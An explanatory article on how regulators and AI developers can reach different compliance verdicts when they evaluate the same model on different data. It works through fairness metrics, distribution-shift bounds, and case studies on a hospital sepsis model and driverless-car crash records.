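# When regulators and AI developers evaluate models on different data: detecting the mismatch and sharing data for audits

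## What does it mean for a regulator and a developer to use different evaluation data?

An AI developer builds or supplies a model, and a regulator is the public body that decides whether the model complies with a standard. Both can check compliance by running the model on a set of test cases, called evaluation data, and computing a number. They often use different evaluation data, so they can get different answers about the same model even when both test it honestly.

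Suppose a lender's model approves people only if their income is above a fixed multiple of the repayments. The lender runs the model on its own recent applicants, and it approves 60 per cent of group A and 54 per cent of group B. The regulator runs the same model on a national sample of adults, and it again approves 60 per cent of group A but only 42 per cent of group B, because only 42 per cent of group B in that sample have enough income. If the rule says that the lower approval rate must be at least four fifths of the higher, the lender passes on its own figures (0.54/0.60 = 0.90) and fails on the regulator's (0.42/0.60 = 0.70). The results differ because the two sides tested the model on different people. Neither side cheated or miscalculated, and the model would treat any given person the same way in both tests.

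The figures are made up, but the situation is recognised. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditor who sends invented client profiles to a bank's lending model without knowing who the bank's clients are. It warns that the results can mislead.

### The score depends on the data as well as the model

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) expresses the compliance score as a function S(w; x) of the model w and the data x. A higher score is better, and a model passes if its score reaches a threshold between 0 and 1. For the same model w, the developer computes S(w; x_D) on its own data and the regulator computes S(w; x_R) on different data.

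Many kinds of test fit this form. S could be the share of scans that a medical model reads correctly, or the share of dangerous requests that a language model declines, in which case x is a list of prompts. People tend to forget x and speak of "the model's fairness gap" as if it were a fixed property. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that the usual shorthand for fairness leaves out the population, which hides the fact that nobody can measure fairness without access to that population. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) include the population by writing the gap as a function of both the classifier and the distribution of people's features within each group. They add that one query cannot reveal a gap between averages, so x has to stand for a whole dataset here and not a single record.

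### Three datasets, not two

It is tempting to picture two datasets, one of them right. There are really three things to keep apart. The developer's evaluation data cover the cases it has met, such as past applicants or the patients of the hospitals it supplies. The regulator's data come from wherever a public body can get them: a census, a survey, a public benchmark, profiles that its staff write. The third is the target population, meaning the people or cases about which the compliance claim has to hold. Usually nobody has a complete dataset of that one, since it includes people who have yet to apply. (The data on which the developer trained the model are a separate matter again.)

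Whether the regulator's or the lender's data are unrepresentative depends on which population the claim is about. If the rule protects people who actually apply to this lender, the lender's records are close to the target and the national sample is largely irrelevant. If it protects anyone who might want a loan, the lender's records are the ones to doubt, especially because the lender chose where to advertise. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume the first view. They treat the platform's own distribution as the true one and the auditor's departure from it as an error, which they call population bias. That assumption suits their purpose, but a regulator need not accept it.

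Both sides can also be wrong at once. Suppose the lender is about to take applications online, and 51 per cent of group B among next year's applicants will clear the income line. The correct ratio is then 0.85, so the lender's 0.90 is too high and the regulator's 0.70 is too low, although the lender's verdict happens to be right.

Agreement between the regulator's and the developer's results also proves little. Bornstein and colleagues assume that both sides' data come from one distribution, citing standardised data collection, as in US guidance on clinical trials, and the shared benchmarks of language-model research. This is reasonable up to a point, but if both sides run the same benchmark, their scores will match however poorly it represents the people who will use the model.

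### Two fairness measures and one distance

Most of the measured evidence on this problem concerns fairness, and two measures recur in it.

The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

gap = | P(favourable | group A) − P(favourable | group B) |

On the lender's applicants it is 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

The *disparate impact ratio* divides the lower of the same two rates by the higher, which gives 0.90 for the lender's applicants. By convention, a ratio under 0.8 is a warning sign. This "four-fifths rule" developed in US employee selection, under guidelines that the federal employment-discrimination agency now plans to rescind. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Researchers still use 0.8 as a benchmark, well beyond hiring.

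| Who is in the data | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's past applicants | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 0.90 |
| Regulator's national sample | 60% | 42% | 18 points | 0.70 |
| Next year's applicants (target) | 60% | 51% | 9 points | 0.85 |

The two measures can lead to different results. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues translate the 80 per cent rule into a maximum gap of 0.2, which is exact only when the favoured group's rate is 100 per cent. At a rate of 60 per cent, a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of 12 points, so the regulator's 18-point gap would pass the 0.2 limit but fail the 80 per cent rule. The disagreement can be much larger on real data. *Adult* is a standard research dataset from the 1994 US census, on which models predict who earns more than $50,000. For a classifier on that dataset, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for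 Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a gap between the sexes of 0.170 and a ratio of 0.078. The classifier would pass a 0.2 limit on the gap, even though these figures imply favourable predictions for roughly 18 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women.

A third quantity describes the datasets and leaves the model out. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common:

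δ(P, Q) = max over events F of | P(F) − Q(F) |

Suppose groups A and B each make up half of both the lender's data and the regulator's. The event whose probability differs most between the two datasets is "belongs to group B and clears the income line", at 0.27 in the lender's data and 0.21 in the regulator's, so the distance is 0.06. Replacing 6 of every 100 records would turn one mix into the other. That small change moves the parity gap by 12 percentage points because it affects only group B, which is half the sample.

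### Chance differences and real ones

Two datasets from the same population will still give slightly different scores. This is *sampling error*, and it is a different thing from *data mismatch*, where the populations behind the datasets differ. Write P_D and P_R for those populations, and S(w; P) for the score the model would get on everyone in P. Then:

S(w; x_R) − S(w; x_D) = [ S(w; P_R) − S(w; P_D) ] + ( e_R − e_D )

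The expression in square brackets is the effect of the mismatch, and it does not shrink as the samples grow. The e terms do shrink, because they are the amounts by which each finite sample's result differs from the value for its own population.

Whether chance could explain the disagreement depends on the sample size. If the lender and the regulator had each tested 200 people per group, the standard error of the difference between their two gaps would be about 7 points, so a 12-point disagreement could easily be due to chance. With 20,000 people per group, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and chance would not be a plausible explanation.

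Audits are often closer to the first case than one might expect, because the size of the smallest group matters most. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares true-positive rates (the share of actual positives that a model catches) by race on hospital records of diabetes patients. Two of the groups have 43 and 31 readmissions, so catching one more readmission in the smaller group raises its rate by about 3 percentage points. The paper treats sampling alone as enough to leave a verdict unsettled whenever the 95 per cent interval around the score contains the pass mark, which seems right.

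Sampling error does not average out when the score is an absolute gap, because chance differences in either direction count as a gap. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a model with a true rate of 50 per cent in each of two groups. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the measured gap averages 1.99 points, although the true gap is zero. So if a developer has a million records and a regulator has a few thousand, the regulator will tend to find a larger gap in a nearly even-handed model, even when there is no mismatch between their data.

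More data does not fix a mismatch between evaluation datasets, and it can increase confidence in a wrong answer. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of decisions about people in different cities. Even a fair system scores above zero on their measure, by an amount that depends on the local geography. They set the pass mark so that the audit should flag 5 per cent of fair systems. When they used a pass mark from another population, the audit flagged up to 21.0 per cent of fair systems, and larger samples made the failure relatively worse. Recalibrating on the audited population brought the figure back to between 3.4 and 6.2 per cent, but the share of unfair systems that the audit caught fell from 27.4 to 22.4 per cent. This suggests that the threshold, as well as the score, can be specific to a particular population.

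### How the data come to differ

In the lender example, the two datasets differ in their **mix of cases**, with the same sorts of people appearing in different proportions. Weighting the same records differently can also change the mix. Ceross and Zhu used one set of US census records and one set of employment predictions to test whether regularly updating a model had narrowed the gap between Black and White people's false-positive rates. Updating narrowed the gap by 0.691 points on average when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.528 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represents. Both weightings are legitimate, but they describe different populations.

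Some scores survive a change of mix better than others. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) treats the case where two populations differ only in how common the outcome is within each group. It proves that the true-positive and false-positive rates of each group then carry over unchanged, whereas approval rates do not. The reason is plain from the arithmetic. If a share p of a group would repay, then

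approval rate = (true-positive rate × p) + (false-positive rate × (1 − p))

Suppose the model approves 80 per cent of people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not. If half of a group would repay (p = 0.5), the model approves 50 per cent of the group. If 70 per cent would repay (p = 0.7), it approves 62 per cent, even though its error rates are the same. A regulator and a developer whose data differ in p could therefore agree on error rates and still disagree about demographic parity.

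The two sides may also use **different labels or recording rules**. One may count a loan as bad after three missed payments and the other only after a write-off. This doesn't affect approval rates, but it changes every measure that depends on who repaid. The lender also learns the outcome only for people it lent to. The two sides may sort people into groups differently as well. In US mortgage records, *Same Model, Different People* keeps a separate "joint" category for applications whose two applicants differ in the attribute under study, such as race. An auditor who classified those applications by the first applicant's race would get different group rates from the same records.

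The regulator's and developer's data may also come from different **times**. A lender's file from three years ago and a regulator's survey from last month reflect different economic conditions, and Ceross and Zhu note that an unchanged model's error rates can change as the population does.

Group membership may also be **missing or estimated**. Fairness research often assumes that the auditor knows each person's race or sex, but *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) observes that real audits frequently lack this information, as well as enough records and some of the model's inputs. An auditor may then estimate membership, for instance from where people live, and errors in the estimates mix the groups together. If the groups are equal in size and the auditor misplaces a fraction q of each at random, the measured gap is (1 − 2q) times the real one. With one person in five misplaced,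 the regulator's 18-point gap shrinks to 10.8 points and its ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, so the lender passes on the same sample it had failed on.

This form of the question comes from Bornstein and colleagues, whose model of AI regulation as an auction is based on the assumption that the regulator's and developers' data come from the same distribution. They call the case where the data differ "a critical next step" and suggest two remedies, without developing either in detail. Developers could give the regulator some or all of their data, or the regulator could collect its own data and compare the distributions. If the two differ greatly, the regulator could collect more data or use data contributed by developers.

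## How far can different data move a compliance score?

Changing only the share of urban applicants in the data can turn a clear pass into a clear fail. Suppose a model approves 70 per cent of group A and 66 per cent of group B among urban applicants, but 60 per cent of group A and 36 per cent of group B among rural applicants. Urban applicants make up 90 per cent of each group in the developer's data and 40 per cent of each group in the regulator's.

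| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (90% urban) | 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.69 | 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Regulator (40% urban) | 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.64 | 0.4 × 0.66 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.48 | 0.75 |

With a pass mark of 0.8, the model passes on the developer's data and fails on the regulator's. It treats the two groups almost equally in urban areas (a ratio of 0.94) and very unequally in rural areas (0.60), and the two datasets have different shares of urban and rural applicants. For an urban share u, the ratio is (0.36 + 0.30u) / (0.60 + 0.10u), which reaches 0.8 when u is about 55 per cent. If both sides reported urban and rural applicants separately, their figures would match exactly.

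The same four approval rates produce a wider range of ratios if the groups' urban shares differ. If 90 per cent of group A but only 40 per cent of group B were urban, the ratio would be 0.48/0.69 = 0.70. If those shares were swapped, it would be 0.63/0.64 = 0.98.

### A limit on how far an average can move

Many compliance scores are averages. Each case gets a mark s(x) between 0 and 1 (1 for a correct diagnosis, say, and 0 for a wrong one), and the score is the mean. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probability of case x in the developer's population P and the regulator's population Q. The two scores then differ by

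S(P) − S(Q) = Σ s(x) × [p(x) − q(x)]

Some cases are more common in P and the rest are at least as common in Q. Since p and q each sum to 1, the total excess on one side equals the total excess on the other. That total is the total variation distance δ. The sum is largest when the model scores 1 on every case that P over-represents and 0 on all the others, and it then equals δ. So:

| S(P) − S(Q) | ≤ δ

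If the two populations are 0.06 apart, a model's accuracy cannot differ between them by more than 6 percentage points, whatever the model.

The same sum shows why the actual error is usually smaller. The two scores differ by exactly δ times the difference between the model's mean mark on the cases that P over-represents and its mean mark on those that Q over-represents. A model that performs equally well on both kinds of case therefore gets the same score, however large the mismatch. In the urban and rural example, δ is 0.5, so an average could move by as much as 50 points. But if the groups are equal in size, the model approves 68 per cent of urban applicants and 48 per cent of rural ones, so the overall approval rate moves by 0.5 × 20 = 10 points.

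### Why small groups are most exposed

Fairness measures compare rates within groups, and these can move further than an overall average. The approval rate in group G is the share of all records that are approved members of G, divided by the share that are members of G:

P(approved | G) = P(approved and in G) / P(G)

Moving from P to Q can change the numerator by up to δ and the denominator by up to δ. Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025), in *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks*, a paper on learning logical formulas, needed a general result of this kind and proved it in two steps. Replacing the numerator first changes the rate by at most δ/P(G). Replacing the denominator then changes it by at most δ/P(G) again, because the numerator is never larger than the denominator. Together:

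| P(approved | G) − Q(approved | G) | ≤ 2δ / P(G)

This limit is valid but looser than necessary, since the two steps cannot both contribute their full amount at once. A different argument removes the factor of 2. Let r be the group's approval rate in Q. Each approved member of G gets a mark of 1 − r, each refused member gets −r, and everyone outside the group gets 0. The average mark is zero in Q, and in P it is P(G) times the difference between the group's approval rates in P and Q. The highest and lowest marks are exactly 1 apart, so the limit on averages applies and the two average marks differ by at most δ. Dividing by P(G) shows that the approval rates differ by at most δ/P(G).

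Data can reach that limit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records belong to the group. Replacing 10 refused members with 10 approved ones alters 1 per cent of the data and raises the group's approval rate by 10 points. For two populations only 0.02 apart, the limits are:

| Group's share of the data | Largest possible change in its rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 points |
| 20% | 10 points |
| 10% | 20 points |
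| 5% | 40 points |
| 2% | 100 points |

The limit in the last row rules nothing out, because a 2 per cent difference is enough to replace the whole group. *Independent Process Approximations for Random Combinatorial Structures* (2013) gives the general condition for such approximations, which is that the probability of the conditioning event (here, belonging to the group) must be large relative to the original error. This matters most when the audit covers many groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) scores a model by its largest disparity across all the protected groups, so one small and badly represented group can determine the result.

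### Gaps and ratios

A parity gap is the difference between two group rates, so the errors in both can add up, and the limit becomes δ/P(A) + δ/P(B). For two groups of equal size, this is four times the distance. The ratio of the rates can be even more sensitive. Suppose a model approves 50 of 500 people in group A and 45 of 500 in group B, for a ratio of 0.90. If 10 approved people in group A replace 10 of the approved people in group B, the rates become 60/510 and 35/490, or 11.8 and 7.1 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.61. The gap grows only from 1 to 4.6 percentage points, but changing one record in a hundred has turned a pass into a clear fail under the four-fifths rule.

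Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) make the same point about ratios in general in *Beyond Internal Data*. Ratios are most sensitive to error when approvals are rare. An error of 3 points in group B's rate moves the ratio by 0.05 if the model approves 60 per cent of group A, and by 0.6 if it approves 5 per cent. Hiring tools that shortlist a few applicants in a hundred fall into the second case.

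The gap behaves differently. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) studies covariate shift, in which the mix of people's features changes but the relation between features and outcomes does not. It finds that a group's contribution to the parity gap is potentially most sensitive when the model approves about half of the group. One way to see why is to give each type of person in the group a weight w, equal to how many times more common that type is in the second population than in the first. The change in the group's approval rate r is then the covariance between w and the decision, which cannot exceed

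(standard deviation of w) × √( r(1 − r) )

With a standard deviation of 0.2, a rate of 50 per cent can move by up to 10 points and a rate of 5 per cent by up to 4.4 points. An increase of 4.4 points would nearly double the lower rate. A regulator who limits the gap should therefore worry most about groups with approval rates near 50 per cent, while one who limits the ratio should worry most about groups with low rates.

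### A model whose unfairness appears in only one dataset

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues construct an example to prove that an audit can misstate the parity gap by the full total variation distance between the platform's real users and the auditor's data. Each person in the example has three features: group membership a (0 or 1, equally likely), a switch b (0 or 1), and a number c that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Among the real users, b is always 0. In the auditor's data, b is 1 for a fraction α of people, independently of their group, and nothing else differs, so the total variation distance is α.

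The model uses one of two rules. If b is 0, it approves everyone whose c is above one half, which treats both groups alike. If b is 1, it approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. The platform's users only ever meet the first rule, so their parity gap is zero. In the auditor's data the gap is

(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

With α at 0.25, the auditor would see approval rates of 62.5 and 37.5 per cent, a ratio of 0.60, in a model that treats its actual users equally. The construction also works with the two datasets swapped, which is more worrying for a regulator. If b marks people who apply through a broker, and the regulator's data contain none of them, the regulator will measure a gap of zero in a model that discriminates against every broker's client in group 0. The proof extends to two other common measures, equality of opportunity and equalised odds, which compare error rates. All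 three measures coincide if everyone in the data deserves approval.

The theorem shows that some model and some pair of populations produce an error of α, but it doesn't show how often real ones do. Few real models switch between perfect fairness and total exclusion based on a feature that one dataset lacks. The error can also exceed α. In the earlier lender example, the gap moved by twice the distance because the whole difference fell on one group, whereas in the theorem's construction it falls on both groups equally.

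### How different is different?

Total variation distance ignores how far apart two cases are. It treats incomes of £30,000 and £30,001 as different cases, just as it does £30,000 and £90,000. Two files of exact incomes with no figure in common are therefore at distance 1, even if the incomes are nearly the same, and the limits above then allow any error.

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the records in one dataset must change to turn it into the other. In its strictest version, no record may change by more than a fixed amount, so only decisions near the model's cut-off can change. Suppose 3 per cent of group B have incomes less than £500 below the lender's cut-off. Changing every income by less than £500 can then raise the group's approval rate by at most 3 percentage points. The paper's audit applies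 this idea to report the largest disparity across all datasets within a chosen distance of the auditor's own.

Their method treats group membership and true outcomes as fixed, so it only covers datasets with the same share of each group, and the same frequency of outcomes within each group, as the original. This excludes some of the most common mismatches, such as a regulator's sample in which a larger share of group B would repay. Total variation is still valid for those mismatches, though it is crude.

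### A Californian model and the other states

The limits describe the worst case, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also tested a plausible mismatch on real records. They took a model trained on US census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and measured its parity gap between the sexes. They then estimated the gap from other states' data, as an auditor without Californian data would have to. The gap was 0.01 on Californian data, and the estimates from other states were off by about 0.13 on average.

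They count a verdict as wrong if the estimated gap exceeds 0.2. By that measure, data from six states would have misled the auditor: Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho and Utah. These are false alarms because the audit concerns Californians, towards whom the model is nearly even-handed. The Nebraska result would be valid if the question were how the model treats people in Nebraska.

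The count of six wrong verdicts from the fifty alternatives in the dataset depends heavily on the 0.2 limit, which is only a rough equivalent of the 80 per cent rule. If the model predicted a high income for half of the favoured sex, the rule would allow a gap of only 0.10. An average-sized error alone would then be enough to fail the model, and probably far more than six states would be misleading.

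The experiment covers one model, one prediction task and one protected attribute, so 0.13 is not a general estimate of the error caused by mismatched data. But it shows that an auditor can be badly wrong even with ordinary data. Every dataset came from the same national source, with the same questions and the same definition of income, yet the error was more than ten times the gap the auditor was trying to measure.

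An auditor with no real records is in a harder position. In a second experiment, on the *Adult* dataset and on the newer census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues had the auditor invent profiles, knowing the possible values of each attribute but not how common they are. The auditor picked each value with equal probability, so implausible profiles, such as a widowed teenager with a doctorate, were as likely as ordinary ones. As the number of queries grew, the estimated parity gap settled on a wrong value. When the platform released privacy-protected records, as the paper proposes, the estimate came much closer to the true gap with modest samples.

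### When each side holds half of the data

A regulator and a developer may also hold different variables about similar people. A bank might have its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, while a census has occupation and ethnicity but not savings. Computing a parity gap requires all three for the same people. Many populations are consistent with both datasets, and they can have different parity gaps.

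Ramineni and colleagues measured the width of that range by simulating 1,000 populations described by three yes-or-no variables. They gave each population a random model and split the population into two partial files in 25 ways, one consistent and 24 with some mismatch between the files. For each of the 25,000 cases, they calculated the parity gaps and ratios that the two files allowed. The range always contained the true value, but it was wide, averaging 0.569 for the gap and 1.828 for the ratio. Their ratio can exceed 1 because they divide the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's. Averaged across all cases, the mean of the possible gaps differed from the true gap by only −0.002. But the error varied from case to case, with a standard deviation of 0.151, which is too large for an audit with a limit of 0.2.

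The mismatch between the files hardly affected the range of possible gaps, whose width averaged 0.56 to 0.57 whether the files agreed perfectly or conflicted strongly. The range was wide because the link between savings and ethnicity was missing, and it would have stayed wide even if a regulator had made the two populations identical. Random populations are a severe test, since real variables tend to have more regular relationships. On a simplified version of *Adult*, every possible ratio was below 0.8, so the two partial files were enough to determine the verdict, though not the exact ratio.

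Assuming how the missing columns relate gives a single figure, but the assumption may be wrong. Two such assumptions gave ratios within 0.001 of the true value for race in *COMPAS*, a dataset of US criminal defendants. For sex in *Adult*, the ratios were off by 0.047 and 0.162.

### Borrowed pass marks

A regulator that measures the right population can still reach the wrong verdict if it takes the pass mark from a different one. When Jafta and colleagues simulated audits with a borrowed pass mark, the audits flagged far more than the intended 5 per cent of fair systems. Their score compares pairs of people with similar merits who live in different areas. It rises when the person in the area with more of the protected group gets the worse decision, which sometimes happens by chance even in a fair system.

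They set the pass mark at the score that 5 per cent of 2,000 simulated fair cities exceeded. Each city had 800 people, and only merit affected decisions. They then applied this pass mark to fair cities where bad outcomes also clustered in certain districts for innocent reasons, such as a weak local job market. Of these cities, 21.0 per cent failed when the auditor knew each person's true merit and each area's true make-up, and 9.2 per cent failed when the auditor had to estimate them. The second figure is lower because estimation blurred the score, which also reduced the share of unfair cities that the audit caught from 68.4 to 27.0 per cent.

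Innocent clustering barely changed the average score of a fair city, but it increased the spread between cities. The system looks unfair in a city where the weak job market happens to lie where the protected group lives, and better than fair where it lies elsewhere. Differences between cities accounted for 8 per cent of the variance in scores without clustering and 67 per cent with it.

That is why larger samples did not solve the problem. Testing more residents of a city reduces the chance error in that city's score, but it does not move the job market. In the runs where the auditor knew the true merit and make-up, the standard deviations were:

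| Residents tested | Spread within a city | Spread between cities | Fair cities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0046 | 0.0050 | 25.0% |
| 800 | 0.0033 | 0.0047 | 21.0% |
| 1,600 | 0.0023 | 0.0046 | 17.8% |

The false alarms fall a little, but only because the pass mark stayed at the value set for cities of 800 residents. A regulator would more naturally set a stricter mark for larger audits, because scores for fair cities without clustering vary less in large samples. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests the false-alarm rate would then rise with sample size, from about 17 per cent at 400 residents to about 30 per cent at 1,600.

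These are artificial cities, and Jafta and colleagues deliberately chose clustering that is hard to tell apart from discrimination, so real false-alarm rates could be lower. The regulator can also wrongly clear an unfair system. Jafta and colleagues show both errors in two cities picked as illustrations, using a borrowed pass mark of 0.0441. The regulator would fail City A, which is fair but scores above the mark at 0.0468, and clear City B, which is unfair but scores below it at 0.0405. Both verdicts reverse if each city's pass mark is based on what a fair system would score there, which gives 0.0508 for City A and 0.0396 for City B. No single pass mark gets both cities right, because the fair one has the higher score.

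## What has happened when outsiders measured real systems on other data?

When outsiders run a commercial AI system on their own data, they can get a very different result from the developer's. Showing why is harder, because a new dataset tends to come with other changes, such as a different definition of the outcome or different software settings, and any of these can change the score.

### A sepsis model in American hospitals

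Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who does not. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

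Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's own hospital and measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were for patients who went on to have sepsis during that stay.

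The Michigan team changed the definition of sepsis and which scores counted, as well as the hospital. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The timing matters because the model used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score, and counting that score credits the model with detecting what the doctor already suspected. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

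The AUC fell by 13 to 20 points when the patients and the definition changed together, and we can't tell from the Michigan figures alone how much each change contributed. Two 2026 studies give a better idea of how much each can matter.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the original model and its replacement on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis throughout. The original model has fixed coefficients, so every hospital runs the same formula. Its AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the samples were so large that chance cannot explain the difference.

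In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored the replacement model on the same 198,494 visits under three official definitions of sepsis. They used the model as trained at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. With the same model and definition, the AUC also depended on which patients were included. Under Sepsis-3, it was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

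| What varied | What stayed the same | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Four health systems | Original model, one definition | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Three definitions of sepsis | Replacement model, same patients | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| How patients arrived and whether they stayed | Replacement model, one definition | 0.75 to 0.92 |

The last row probably reflects how easy some patients are to classify. About 70 per cent of the patients without sepsis in the Boston data went home from the emergency department, and most of them would have looked much healthier than a patient with sepsis. Including them gives the model many easy comparisons. A developer that tests on everyone who arrives at the emergency department and a regulator that tests only on admitted patients could therefore get scores 14 points apart even if they agreed on every diagnosis.

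The effect of timing is less consistent. When Dutta and colleagues discarded every score produced after the first order for lactic acid (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis), the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Discarding scores produced after the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not change the AUC.

The spread across the four health systems shows a data effect most clearly, because the formula and the definition were the same in all four. "Data" here includes local practice as well as the patients, since hospitals differ in how soon they order tests and what they write down. The spread is also about as wide as the original gap between Epic and Michigan. Other outside tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*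 (2026). Different patients could therefore account for all of the 2021 shortfall, but so could the definition and the timing together.

### The replacement model

Epic released the replacement in 2022. Its developers trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues found 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. One of these results was below Epic's range and two were above it, so testing a product on other data does not always lower its score. The replacement also beat the original at all four sites, but more than 100 health organisations still used the original in August 2025.

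The model did best where more sepsis began in the emergency department (71.5 per cent of cases at Emory, compared with 38.9 per cent at Michigan). Sepsis that begins later, in people already ill with something else, is harder to predict. Wong and colleagues suggest that this and the more complex patients at the two specialist centres are likely explanations. They cannot isolate the effect of when sepsis began, partly because all four sites had tuned the model to their own records, so the versions differed.

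A model with similar AUCs at two hospitals can also perform differently in practice. At Emory, an alert level of 37 out of 100 caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Michigan would have had to lower the level to 14 to catch the same share, and 87 per cent of the patients flagged would not have had sepsis. If a regulator approved the model with one national alert level, its performance would differ considerably between the two hospitals.

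The choice of which cases to count also had a large effect. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are unstable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8 per cent of cases at Emory and 30.1 per cent at Michigan. If a regulator counted them as missed, the share of cases caught would fall from 60 per cent to 54 per cent at Emory and 42 per cent at Michigan.

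These figures also call for caution because the hospitals were already using the model's alerts. Sepsis-3 identifies infections partly from the cultures and antibiotics that doctors order, so an alert could prompt those orders and help create the case it appears to predict. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier level at all four sites, which suggests that the effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model with its scores hidden from staff.

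### Driverless cars and missing miles

Ten crashes could be a good safety record or a terrible one, depending on how far the cars drove and where. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines three US sources of evidence on automated driving and argues that people use two of them for comparisons that those two cannot support.

California required companies testing automated cars on its roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are, roughly, occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. Disengagements per mile are a poor basis for ranking companies, because each company chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, and companies differed in how they reported. A company that sends its cars into heavy traffic to look for faults can have a higher rate than one that tests in a quiet suburb, even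 if its software is better. The reports also left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation. California has since adopted rules that require other safety information, so even one company's figures may not be comparable over time.

The second source is a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars and driver-assistance systems. The reports are useful for spotting problems, but they do not include how many miles the vehicles drove without crashing. Early reports may be incomplete or unverified, and several can describe the same crash. Companies also differ in how much they learn about crashes. A robotaxi operator can usually inspect its own vehicle, whereas a carmaker may depend on hearing from a customer.

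Waymo, which runs robotaxis, can use its own records to supply the number of miles driven, which raw crash counts lack. In a study discussed by Lin and colleagues, Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 7.14 million miles, with no human driver on board, with estimated rates for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than raw counts, but only for the places and driving conditions that both sides share. A result from dry city streets, for example, does not carry over to snow or motorways.

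A fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers must count the same kinds of crashes, as well as cover the same roads. Suppose both groups have five minor crashes per million miles. The robotaxi fleet reports all five, but police records include only two of the human drivers' crashes because people often settle minor ones without calling the police. Comparing the two sets of records would make the robotaxis' crash rate look two and a half times as high.

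Serious crashes are less likely to go unrecorded, but they are rare. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet that was exactly as dangerous would still have a 93 per cent chance of getting through 7.14 million miles without one:

e^(−7.14/100) ≈ 0.93

The fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. Lin and colleagues likewise cite hundreds of millions of miles as the scale needed to show differences in severe outcomes. A study of a few million miles can provide some evidence about minor crashes but very little about deaths.

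The company that operates the cars knows how far they went, on which roads and in what weather, but it also has a commercial interest in the result. An outsider using the federal crash reports is independent but lacks the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. If the outsider gets the mileage from the company, they have to trust it. Lin and colleagues accept that the operator's access is often necessary, and they don't consider operators' studies invalid because of the commercial interest. They ask for open definitions and methods, and for independent replication where feasible.

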